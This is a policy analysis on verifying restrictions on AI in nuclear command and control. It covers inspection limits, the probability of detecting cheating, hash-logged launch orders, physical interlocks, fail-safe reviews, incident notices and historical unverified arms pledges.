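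To verify a ban on machine launch, an inspector has to show that a machine has no way to launch nuclear weapons, and overlooking even one way would invalidate the finding. For example, an inspector who examined only the ordinary Soviet launch consoles would have missed Perimeter's communication rockets.

Under a ban on AI throughout NC3, any AI that inspectors found would be a violation, whatever it did. But they would have to search more than 200 components, many of which also serve conventional forces. Under a ban on AI decision support, inspectors would have to find the software, decide whether it counts as AI, and then establish whether its output reaches anyone who advises the leader.

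Uncrewed vehicles are the most promising case. Gubrud and Altmann think that inspectors could easily check a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles, because most have no room for a person. Altmann lists other visible signs, such as bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. He concedes that too many countries own armed drones for a complete ban to be realistic. If the ban covered only nuclear-armed craft, inspectors would have to tell a nuclear payload from a conventional one, and a state could store the warheads elsewhere until it wanted them. Such a ban should therefore cover the fittings for a nuclear weapon as well as the weapon.

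### When monitoring makes a state less safe

It might seem that states could solve all this by letting inspectors see everything. Coe and Vaynman explain why they rarely do. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. An agreement has to satisfy

*m* ≤ *t* ≤ *s*

where *t* is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, *m* is the lowest chance that would deter it, and *s* is the highest level of openness that is still safe for the state under inspection. Above *s*, the monitoring state learns so much about its rival's forces that it would do better to exploit the knowledge than to keep the agreement. If *m* is greater than *s*, no level of inspection works, even though both states would be better off with an agreement. Satellites avoid the problem when they can reach *m* by themselves, because then the inspected state does not have to open anything.

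Iraq is their clearest example of failure. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his domestic opponents. American officials took his refusal to give inspectors access as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

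In nuclear command, the evidence of compliance is in the same rooms as the secrets a state most needs to keep. An inspector looking for an automatic launch system would have to visit the bunkers and trace the communication links that the state relies on to retaliate. The problem is worst for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, because it has the strongest motive to automate and the most to lose if a rival learns where its command posts are.

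Governments may also resist inspections to hide weakness. Britain resisted inspections of its forces in the early 1930s partly because they would have revealed how far it had let its military stocks run down. A government whose command links are old or unreliable would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

The limits on inspection can change, however. In the first round of the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. In the second round, it proposed access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Both sides understood that this would miss some violations. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military's objections stemmed more from bureaucratic incompetence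 than from real danger. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible. An inspection plan that Moscow or Beijing rejects today may therefore be worth keeping for later.

Coe and Vaynman also consider having a third party do the checking and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep spies out, and the inspections in Iraq are a poor precedent.

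### Hard to distinguish and widely used

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines which technologies make it hardest to check compliance without exposing a state's other secrets. It classifies 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. States need more intrusive monitoring when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, inspectors will see many other things that the state wants to hide.

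| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Civil nuclear plants: agreement with intrusive inspections | Modern drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", where states would refuse the inspections needed to check compliance. An inspector would need access to the inner workings of the software, and states would not allow this because the same algorithms might reveal other military and commercial secrets.

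Inspecting the software of American early-warning satellites and radars for banned AI would reveal information about missile defence as well as nuclear command. The superpowers had a similar problem with anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on them was impossible to verify because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections might disclose too much about American space systems.

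Launch software has one job and no civilian use, so an inspector checking a ban on machine launch would have to distinguish a permitted military program from a forbidden one, rather than military software from civilian. In Vaynman and Volpe's table, this seems to put launch software closer to civil nuclear plants, where states did let inspectors in. They explain that a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's other forces. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but did not mention wider military risks.

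The comparison is only partly reassuring, because launch software is itself one of the most valuable secrets a nuclear-armed state has. A rival who understood it might learn how to stop the weapons from firing. Vaynman and Volpe's second dimension measures how many other secrets surround a technology, but not the danger of revealing the technology itself.

They also place drones in the dead zone, while Gubrud and Altmann think a complete ban on armed drones would be easy to check. Both can be right, depending on the type of drone. A small armed drone may look like a civilian one, but a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range has no commercial counterpart.

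For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use the technology instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but if a machine launched a nuclear weapon, other states would discover the violation only after the launch. This approach would work better for a rule against sending nuclear-armed drones on patrol, because the patrol itself is the violation and other states might observe it before anyone used the weapon.

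### How much detection is enough

Monitoring does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose that a state gains *G* if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses *L* if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *d*, the state can expect cheating to bring

(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L*

This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The chance of detection must exceed 20 percent if *L* is four times *G*, 50 percent if they are equal, and 80 percent if *G* is four times *L*.

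For machine launch, *G* is small for the United States, because its submarines would probably survive a first strike and a secret automatic system would add little. A state that expects an attack to destroy its leadership may see such a system as its only guarantee of retaliation, which would make *G* very large. *L* could be modest for either, because other countries have few ways to punish a nuclear-armed state. The ratio of four to one is therefore plausible for a state that feels secure, but optimistic for one that does not. A state that automated launch to frighten its neighbours would have to tell them, although its claim could be a bluff.

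False accusations raise the threshold. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability *f*, honesty also has an expected cost of *f* × *L*, and the condition becomes

*d* > (*G* + *f* × *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

If *L* is still four times *G*, a 10 percent chance of a false accusation raises the required detection chance from 20 to 28 percent. False accusations matter for software because much of what inspectors find will be ambiguous. For example, a leftover test routine can look like a hidden launch mode.

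Speed is a bigger problem. Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring secret arming allows for the time it takes. Slightly rearranged, it is

[*p* + *t* × (1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *D* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the effort succeeds before the rival can react, *t* is the chance that monitoring exposes an unfinished effort, *S* is the benefit of the agreement that the cheater would lose, *D* is the advantage of having the new weapon over being caught and punished, and *c* is the cost of the effort. Building a missile force takes years, so *p* is low and monitoring has time to work. If a state can install a stored program in an afternoon, *p* is close to 1, the term containing *t* almost disappears, and better monitoring hardly changes the result. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone learns of the new weapon once it exists, because its owner wants to bargain with it, but the Soviet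 Union did not announce Perimeter.

Monitoring can deter a state from developing an automatic launch system over several years, but not from switching one on during a crisis. Even weak monitoring becomes more likely to detect a development program the longer the program runs. A 2.2 percent chance of detection each year adds up to about 20 percent over ten years.

### Could inspectors read the launch software?

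A 20 percent chance of inspecting a launch centre with forbidden software sounds achievable. Suppose a state has 50 centres and would have to install a forbidden program in ten of them to gain anything from it. Inspectors who examined the software at one randomly chosen centre would have that 20 percent chance, and examining two would raise it to 36 percent.

Those figures depend on the generous assumptions that inspectors would recognize the forbidden program, would arrive before the owner could replace it, and would have a list of every place that could send a launch order. If a single command post could fire the whole force, inspectors who examined ten of the 50 sites would have a 20 percent chance of finding that post, and no chance if the state had never declared it.

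Inspection would create a security risk for the inspected state that is hard to limit. To recognize a forbidden launch mode, the inspectors would have to understand how the permitted one works, including how the system authenticates orders and what it does when communication links fail. A rival could use that knowledge to attack the system. The state could fix some of the weaknesses after the visit, but not those that came from the basic design.

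Inspectors might reach 20 percent by reading launch software, but probably no nuclear-armed state would accept the risk. The more promising methods don't require inspectors to read the software.

### Records that show a person gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann would not try to prove what a weapon is able to do. They would have states record what happened each time they used it. Altmann's later article refines the scheme, which works as follows:

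1. When an operator selects a target and gives the order to fire, the state records what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone later changed a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
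3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash and the time.
4. The console sends its hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fired. The order has to come before the shot.
5. An international organization regularly collects the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
6. Months later, the organization can ask for the record of a suspicious or randomly chosen attack. If the record still produces the same hash, nobody has altered it.

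Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks and hashing software is in common use. But the system is still a concept, and he wants engineers to test it in simulations and to study how states might cheat. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

In ICRAC's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann claim that inquiries of this kind would be enough to deter the use of fully autonomous weapons. They limit that claim to weapons used against people and nonstrategic military targets, and say that strategic weapons may need stronger measures. The problem for nuclear weapons is that the evidence would arrive after a launch, when there might be no organization left to ask for it.

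States could still use such records for exercises and missile tests. The records would show what information the officer at the console had, though they would not rule out a hidden automatic mode. For a system like Perimeter, if the records showed that the officer had only a report of explosions and a lost connection during a drill, outsiders could argue that his control was nominal.

### Locks that need a human hand

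In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the operator and commander carry physical keys, and the weapon does not work without them. A physical interlock goes further by leaving a gap in the launch circuit that only a hand-turned switch can close. No software can launch the weapon while the gap is open.

Inspectors can check an interlock without reading any code. They can verify the ban on machine launch by examining wiring, which is much more like counting missiles. Daryl Kimball's proposed firebreak has the same advantage, since whether warning software is connected to launch equipment is a physical fact.

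Permissive action links, the coded locks on most US nuclear weapons, are only a partial precedent for verifying a ban. A correct code opens the lock whether a person or a computer enters it. To verify that a person was involved, the lock would have to require an input that a computer cannot provide.

The method has three main limits. Inspectors need to confirm that no second circuit bypasses the interlock, but the full wiring diagram that would show this may be nearly as sensitive as the launch centre's software. A state might also worry that a rival who had studied the interlock could jam it, leaving the weapons useless when the leader ordered their use. And an interlock cannot show whether the person who turns the switch has any real information or freedom to refuse.

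Engineers know how to build interlocks, but letting foreigners inspect them is untested. Inspectors under the missile treaties mostly made simple measurements, which is quite different from tracing a launch circuit. Altmann suggests that states could try out his glass boxes together, as Britain and Norway did with methods for checking nuclear disarmament. They could use a mock launch centre that contains no real secrets. A successful trial would show that the method works, but each state would still have to decide whether to allow it at a real site.

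### Secure chips and cryptographic proofs

Much recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, is about rules for large-scale AI development and deployment. One idea is to build controls into AI chips so that the hardware can limit or report what it runs. Another is to use a cryptographic proof, which lets a computer's owner show that the machine ran an agreed program without revealing the data it processed.

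In nuclear command, these methods would suit declared early-warning software. Suppose American and Russian experts had agreed on a filter without machine learning. A secure chip in the warning centre could calculate the hash of the program it was running, and inspectors could compare it with the hash of the agreed version. If the two matched, inspectors would know that nobody had replaced the filter, without seeing any radar data.

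These methods are much less useful for checking a ban on machine launch. A proof covers only the computer that produces it, so it cannot rule out a second computer in another room. An article in War on the Rocks places large AI computing clusters between technologies that are easy to inspect and those that are very hard to inspect, like biotechnology, because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation. An automatic launch rule needs no such cluster and could run on the kind of old computer that nuclear command systems already contain.

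Verification technology is also immature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. This helps with rules on commercial AI, but less with nuclear command, where states want the technology because it might spare them from granting physical access.

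Another obstacle is that both states must trust the chip. The inspecting state must believe that the owner has not tampered with it, and the owner must believe that nothing in it could spy on or disable the command system. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, developers could reduce these worries to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control. But his argument is about training large models in data centres, and a government would surely be more cautious about a device in the system that launches its weapons.

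### Inspections on demand

In a challenge inspection, one state names a suspicious site and the other has to admit inspectors at short notice. The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes do not produce weapons, shows why inspectors need access to undeclared sites. Baker reports that the agency's original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite this system. Governments then strengthened it, and the agency can now investigate suspect sites much more easily in the many states that have signed the newer agreements.

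Challenge inspections would work best for uncrewed vehicles, because a state cannot easily hide a large torpedo in the hours before inspectors arrive, particularly if satellites are monitoring the building. Inspections would be less useful against software, which a state can delete before inspectors enter the site. Inspectors might still find physical evidence, such as an undeclared command post, an unexplained cable or a missing interlock.

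A request to enter a command bunker could also be dangerous. Rivals are most likely to suspect each other during a crisis, when the inspected state has the most reason to think the inspectors are gathering targets. If it refuses, the other side may take this as proof of cheating, as American officials did with Iraq. A treaty could suspend such requests during a crisis, but that is when a state would be most tempted to switch on an automatic system.

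Altmann also wants states to accept observers at military exercises. For nuclear command, foreign officers could watch a rehearsal and see which steps people carried out. The host would arrange what they saw, but it would be hard to show observers one system and rely on another without training crews for both.

### Spies and people who talk

Much of the evidence about a hidden launch system would probably come from people. After the Gulf War, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The IAEA also depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

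For autonomous weapons, Kallenborn suggests intercepting orders and discussions, and looking for changes in doctrine, training and organization, since a military has to integrate any new weapon into all three. The same evidence might reveal an automatic launch system, because people have to write the procedure for switching it on and maintain its sensors.

The number of people involved makes a large difference. If each person who knows about a violation has a small, independent chance *w* of revealing it in a given year, and *n* people know, then

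chance that someone reveals it = 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a violation has a 0.25 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is 22 percent with 100 people but only 5 percent with 20. Building a new missile takes factories full of workers, while a small team could write an automatic launch program. The state would also have screened that team for loyalty, and in an authoritarian country its members would risk their lives by talking.

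Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that require soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them. A treaty could also protect those who do. Such laws would be most effective where courts are independent of the government, so they would expose violations by democracies more than those by their rivals. Former Soviet officers revealed much of what outsiders know about Perimeter, which shows that insiders do eventually talk, though not necessarily soon enough to help enforce a ban.

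Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002 American agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, but they expected little because Iraq was good at hiding things. Anyone looking for secret software will also be tempted to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. How each country integrates AI into its military is already "obviously a well-kept secret", as Pranay Vaddi said on ChinaTalk.

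### Several weak methods together

None of these methods is likely to reach 20 percent alone against a hidden launch program, but they can add up. If inspections of interlocks had an 8 percent chance of exposing it, intelligence another 8 percent and insiders 6 percent, and if these chances were independent, the total would be

1 − (0.92 × 0.92 × 0.94) ≈ 20%

These percentages are invented, and a state that is good at hiding a program from inspectors may also be good at hiding it from spies. Still, they suggest that a ban on machine launch could be checked well enough to deter a state with little to gain from cheating, even if no one reads its launch software. The same methods would probably not deter a state that sees automation as its only guarantee of retaliation. A ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check because inspectors and satellites can look for the vehicles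 themselves. A ban on AI in decision support would be harder to check because interlocks are irrelevant to it, the software is spread across many offices, and an analyst using a language model leaves little evidence for an inspector to find.

Detection also deters cheating only if the violator expects to face consequences. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the spy, and Coe and Vaynman note that disclosing such evidence can make later cheating harder to detect. The violator goes unpunished if the government stays silent, but if the government accuses it without publishing the evidence, the violator can deny everything, and third countries will have to decide whom to believe about code they have not seen.

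## How adoption could be checked, and promises that cannot be

Shaping how AI is adopted avoids the inspection problem only while each state is just trying to prevent its own mistakes. The European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* describes independent reviews of a state's own nuclear systems as steps that need no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". But if Washington slows down its warning system because Beijing has promised to do the same, it needs to know whether Beijing kept the promise, and satellites can't show how cautiously a crew works.

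### Human control as a matter of degree

An inspector checking a ban on machine launch has to determine whether a weapon can fire without a person acting. Examining the equipment is not enough to show a rival how well people control decision support, because that depends on how often a crew would reject a wrong output.

Two warning centres could run the same filter, each with a human in the loop. In one, the crew might practise on false alerts every month, see the raw radar data beside the filter's score, and have four minutes to decide. In the other, the crew might see only a red box, have 40 seconds to decide, and never have known the filter to be wrong. Both governments could truthfully say that a person approves every alert. A rival that stole the software would still not know which kind of centre it faced.

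The owner may not know how well its crew controls the system either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which records a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, calls AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Participants therefore wanted evaluators to test the people and the software together in realistic conditions. They also wanted tests for model drift, in which performance changes over time, for example because new data no longer resemble the training data.

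Software updates make this testing much harder. A crew that catches 300 realistic false alerts in a row has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100. If the crew can fit in two of these drills a week, the full test takes about three years. A developer who updates the filter monthly will have changed it about 36 times by then, and the early drills will have tested software that is no longer in use. The state could freeze each version for a year or more. It could instead repeat the full test only after major changes, but a rival would then have to trust the state's judgement about which changes were major.

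Control can also weaken without any change to the software. In a crisis, a commander can order the time for review cut from four minutes to one. Staff may also start using a tool for something its evaluators never considered, which the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable called function creep. For example, software that ranks equipment faults for repair crews might end up ranking sensor alerts. The Federation would require a new review, new tests and new authorization before any such change in use, but only someone inside the organization using the tool would notice the change.

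Agreed definitions would help a little. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they do not use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. If the definition said that a crew must see raw sensor data and have at least two minutes, the second warning centre would fail it. Each country's officials would know if their own centre failed, but not whether the other country's did.

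### Safeguards a state wants anyway

A state that drills its crews with false alerts becomes less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not its rivals do the same. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, have built a campaign on this point. They chair the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks. In an essay the organization quotes, they write that every nuclear-armed state has "a vital national interest" in preventing a mistake or security breach from becoming a disaster.

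Such an interest lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, which is *G* / (*G* + *L*). For a safeguard, the gain from cheating unnoticed is

*G* = *c* − *b*

where *c* is what the safeguard costs the state in speed, money or military advantage, and *b* is the safety it gains from keeping it. Suppose that *L*, the loss if the state is caught, is as large as *c*. If the safeguard brings the state no safety of its own, the chance of detection must exceed 50 percent. If its own safety is worth four-fifths of the cost, about 17 percent is enough. Once *b* is larger than *c*, the state has no reason to cheat and nobody needs to watch it.

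| Measure | What the state gains for itself | What it gives up | Need for outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling crews with false alerts | Crews that catch more errors | Training time | Little |
| Protecting training data from tampering | A filter that enemies cannot easily corrupt | Money | Little |
| Waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an alert | Fewer false alarms that reach the leader | Time | Depends on posture |
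| Keeping language models out of strike planning | Less bad advice | Faster options, perhaps faster than a rival's | Considerable |
| Not using AI to track a rival's submarines | Very little | A military advantage | Considerable |

A rule to wait for a second sensor puts a state at little disadvantage unless it relies on launch on warning. A state that does might follow the rule in peacetime but drop it in a crisis, so its rivals would have reason to ask for evidence of compliance that they would not need from other states.

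Governments also misjudge their own interests. A commander may think his crews are excellent and drills waste their time. The benefit *b* influences him only to the extent that he believes in it, so someone outside the chain of command has to look for weaknesses that its members do not expect to find.

### What a fail-safe review does

A fail-safe review looks for risks of unauthorized, mistaken or accidental use. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) defines these terms for the United States. In an unauthorized launch, someone deliberately fires a weapon without a presidential order, for instance through a cyberattack. In a mistaken launch, the president gives the order because of a false warning. In an accidental launch, a system error fires the weapon unintentionally. A ban on machine launch deals mainly with accidents, while a fail-safe review is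 supposed to cover all three risks.

The idea of "fail safe" came from engineering. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 US Air Force memo that applied the term to bombers that would not continue to their targets unless they received specific instructions, so a radio failure would stop the attack.

The United States has completed two comprehensive fail-safe reviews and is the only country known to have carried out any. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, with Nunn's support, chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead an independent committee for the first review. The committee had to assess whether the command system could prevent unauthorized use (negative control) and carry out an authorized order reliably and on time (positive control).

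Kirkpatrick's committee had three working groups, on security, technology and risk reduction. Five study groups also contributed, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's Korean-language summary of the committee's final report, *핵무기 페일 세이프 및 위험감소 연방자문위원회 1992년 최종 보고서 요약* (2026). They covered policy and requirements, weapon systems, nuclear command and control, devices for positive control, and ways to destroy a weapon remotely after launch. The committee finished in 1992 and authorized more than 50 steps, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024).

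The public can trace few changes to those 50 steps because the government has released only a redacted report. Berghofer identifies one, the coded control devices that the US Navy added to its submarine-launched Trident missiles in the late 1990s. Most other American nuclear weapons already had this safeguard. This is good evidence that outsiders can find a gap that an armed service has left open for decades, although the Navy took several years to close it.

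Congress ordered the second review in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022. It covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess attacks. The reviewers had access to classified information but did not belong to the nuclear enterprise. That makes them more credible than a command that tests its own equipment, though they were only "semi-independent", as Berghofer puts it, because the Pentagon chartered the review.

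The review ended in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* adds that Congress received a briefing, whereas Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not. If two specialists in fail-safe reviews give different accounts of whether Congress has heard the results, a foreign government can hardly take the review as evidence of more than its own completion.

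### What AI adds to a review

Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. These assumptions fit a coded lock well, but not a model that learned its own criteria from data.

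Reviewers could therefore no longer check the system one device at a time, because AI "interacts across nuclear systems", as Williams puts it, including through intelligence analysis and cyber operations outside nuclear command. They would have to start from what the leader sees and trace each claim back to its source, noting every point at which software selected, merged or summarized the information. Then they would have to run drills, insert wrong information early in that chain, and record whether anyone caught it.

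They would also need expertise in both AI and nuclear operations. Williams observes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A committee made up only of retired officers might accept a supplier's accuracy score without asking what data it came from, while one made up only of software engineers might overlook that a crew has only seconds to read the display.

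The biggest change would probably be more frequent reviews. The two American reviews ended 32 years apart, which was tolerable for locks and silos but is far too long for software that changes monthly. Andreasen wants the president to make reviews a regular process. For AI, a new model, a new source of data, or a proposal to use an existing tool for another purpose could also trigger an unscheduled review.

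A review can also reach conclusions unrelated to technology. Andreasen's list of possible safeguards includes a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and limits on the president's sole authority to order their use. A committee that examined an AI filter might conclude that the filter was acceptable but that launch on warning was not. This wider scope makes a review more valuable than a software test, but also less welcome to some of the people who would have to commission it.

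### What a state could tell its rivals

A state can describe its safeguards in general terms without disclosing the weaknesses that a complete fail-safe report would reveal to an attacker.

| It could disclose | It would keep secret |
|---|---|
| Who conducted the review, when, and with what access | The weaknesses they found |
| The kinds of AI failure they looked for | The inputs that made the software fail |
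| How many recommendations the government accepted and completed | What each repair changed |
| A rule that independent sensors must agree | The thresholds at which each sensor gives an alert |

France already does some of this in its defence code, which describes governmental control of the nuclear deterrent, including the separation between the people responsible for security and those who would carry out an order. Berghofer considers the code a good example of disclosing information without giving away secrets, and notes that the French parliament receives reports on the system. Britain has no single public document like it. A secretive British body appears to monitor and audit the vulnerability of the deterrent, and Berghofer suggests that the Ministry of Defence describe this body's work much as France describes the work of its special gendarmerie for nuclear weapons.

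Such disclosures show that a state has institutions for finding mistakes, but not how well they work. A number such as "40 of 50 recommendations completed" would be more useful if someone outside the executive could confirm it. In the United States, a congressional committee with classified access might be able to, and a rival could be somewhat reassured if legislators from both parties raised no complaint. China and Russia have no comparable body that an American official would believe, so the same disclosure from them would be less convincing.

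Berghofer admits that Russia and China might not reciprocate, but there has been some unofficial interest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops with experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists a 2026 text on preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use, which the network published with its Western partners and the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, helped lead the group that called in 2023 for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a review. None of the listed workshops was with Russia, Israel or North Korea.

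French officials tend to reject the term "fail-safe" because they regard their system as specific to France, and the campaign's partners have produced a paper on how to translate it into Chinese. The name seems a minor obstacle, since a government can review its systems under any name.

### Test standards, incident notices and joint exercises

If two rivals exchanged their test standards, each would learn what the other considers dangerous. If an American standard counted missed attacks but not false alarms, Chinese officials would have reason to worry about American priorities. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing, which would give such an exchange an agenda. Performance-based standards, such as a maximum yearly risk of accidental launch, would be easier to compare than lists of required features.

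A published standard does not prove that anyone applies it. The two states could get better evidence by testing a harmless example together. Their engineers could build a mock warning filter and train it on public records of space launches, and each side could then apply its own standard to it. If American evaluators rejected a version that Chinese evaluators passed, the two sides could find out why. Each side would learn how competent and strict the other's evaluators were, but not whether the other's military listened to them.

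Incident notices give evidence of actual behaviour. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They promised the same for unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, and for signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording is broad enough to cover a warning filter that malfunctions or comes under cyberattack. No such agreement binds China, and Jiang proposes a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents.

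A rival can check some of these notices against its own information. Suppose American intelligence already knows of ten incidents and China has reported eight of them. The Americans could estimate that China reports about 80 percent of such incidents, though with only ten cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The estimate would also apply only to incidents that outsiders can detect, which would exclude a bad update that a crew noticed and removed within an hour.

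Notices can also fail simply because they don't reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Historians disagree about how dangerous the moment was. An AI incident channel would therefore have to include both diplomats and warning crews, and the two sides should practise using it.

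A state that had ordered an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems could also use the hotline to falsely blame its software. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have the authority to start such attacks, partly because the victim might be unable to tell a malfunction from an order. The victim would have only minutes to decide whether to believe the notice, so a notice is more useful when it includes something checkable, such as the time the sender shut the system down.

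Joint exercises would let rivals observe how each other's crews behave under pressure. Russian officers sat beside American ones in Colorado around New Year 2000 to watch missile-warning data, in case the date change caused false alarms. The two governments agreed in 2000 to build a permanent joint centre in Moscow but never opened it. In a new exercise, each side could bring a warning crew. Both crews would use the same mock AI filter, which would give a false alert after hours of correct ones. Observers would see whether the crews asked for raw data, how long they took, and whether a junior officer felt free to object.

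A joint exercise is the only one of the exchanges that gives direct evidence of how people use an AI system. That evidence is easy to distort, because each side would send its best crew, and a crew that knows the exercise is about automation bias will be unusually suspicious of the machine. Each side might still learn more about its own crews than about its rival's, and that would be reason enough to hold the exercise.

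### Four precedents for unverified restraint

This leaves much that a rival must take on trust. The same is true of a ban on machine launch, since monitoring strong enough to expose a hidden system may be too intrusive for a state to accept. Governments have nevertheless made commitments about nuclear and biological weapons without any way to check them, and four cases suggest when such commitments work.

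On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons meant for use in battle. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992, but neither country's pledges were backed by a treaty or inspections.

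The two countries removed thousands of weapons from ships and forward bases, faster than negotiators could have written a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the initiatives also created favourable conditions for the first fail-safe review. But compliance was incomplete. The United States later accused Russia of keeping ground-force warheads it had promised to eliminate, and Russia replied that the pledges had been political rather than legal. The United States is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, which would reverse part of Bush's pledge.

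In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. Some American missiles would carry no target and others would point at the open ocean, so that a missile launched by accident would be less likely to hit a city. Neither side could check the other's settings, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes or even seconds. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, argued that a Russian missile fired without a target would revert to its wartime target. Both governments appear to have carried out the agreement, but it hardly changed how quickly either could attack.

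The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further on paper, forbidding states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme under the cover of a civilian organization, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people.

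An anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. This history counts against the idea that insiders will expose a violation. If 1,000 people had known enough to reveal the programme, and each had a 0.25 percent chance of doing so each year, someone would very probably have talked within the first two years, rather than after about 15.

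In the fourth case, the United States shared knowledge about nuclear weapon safety. After President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, American officials described the principle publicly, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. In the 1970s, American scientists also gave French scientists discreet guidance on weapon safety. The Soviet Union adopted its own locks, although outsiders cannot say how much the American example contributed. Later cases showed the limits of this method. Washington turned down a Chinese request for help with locks in the 1990s. After 2001, Pakistan worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons, and said that it had developed its own.

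### When such commitments held

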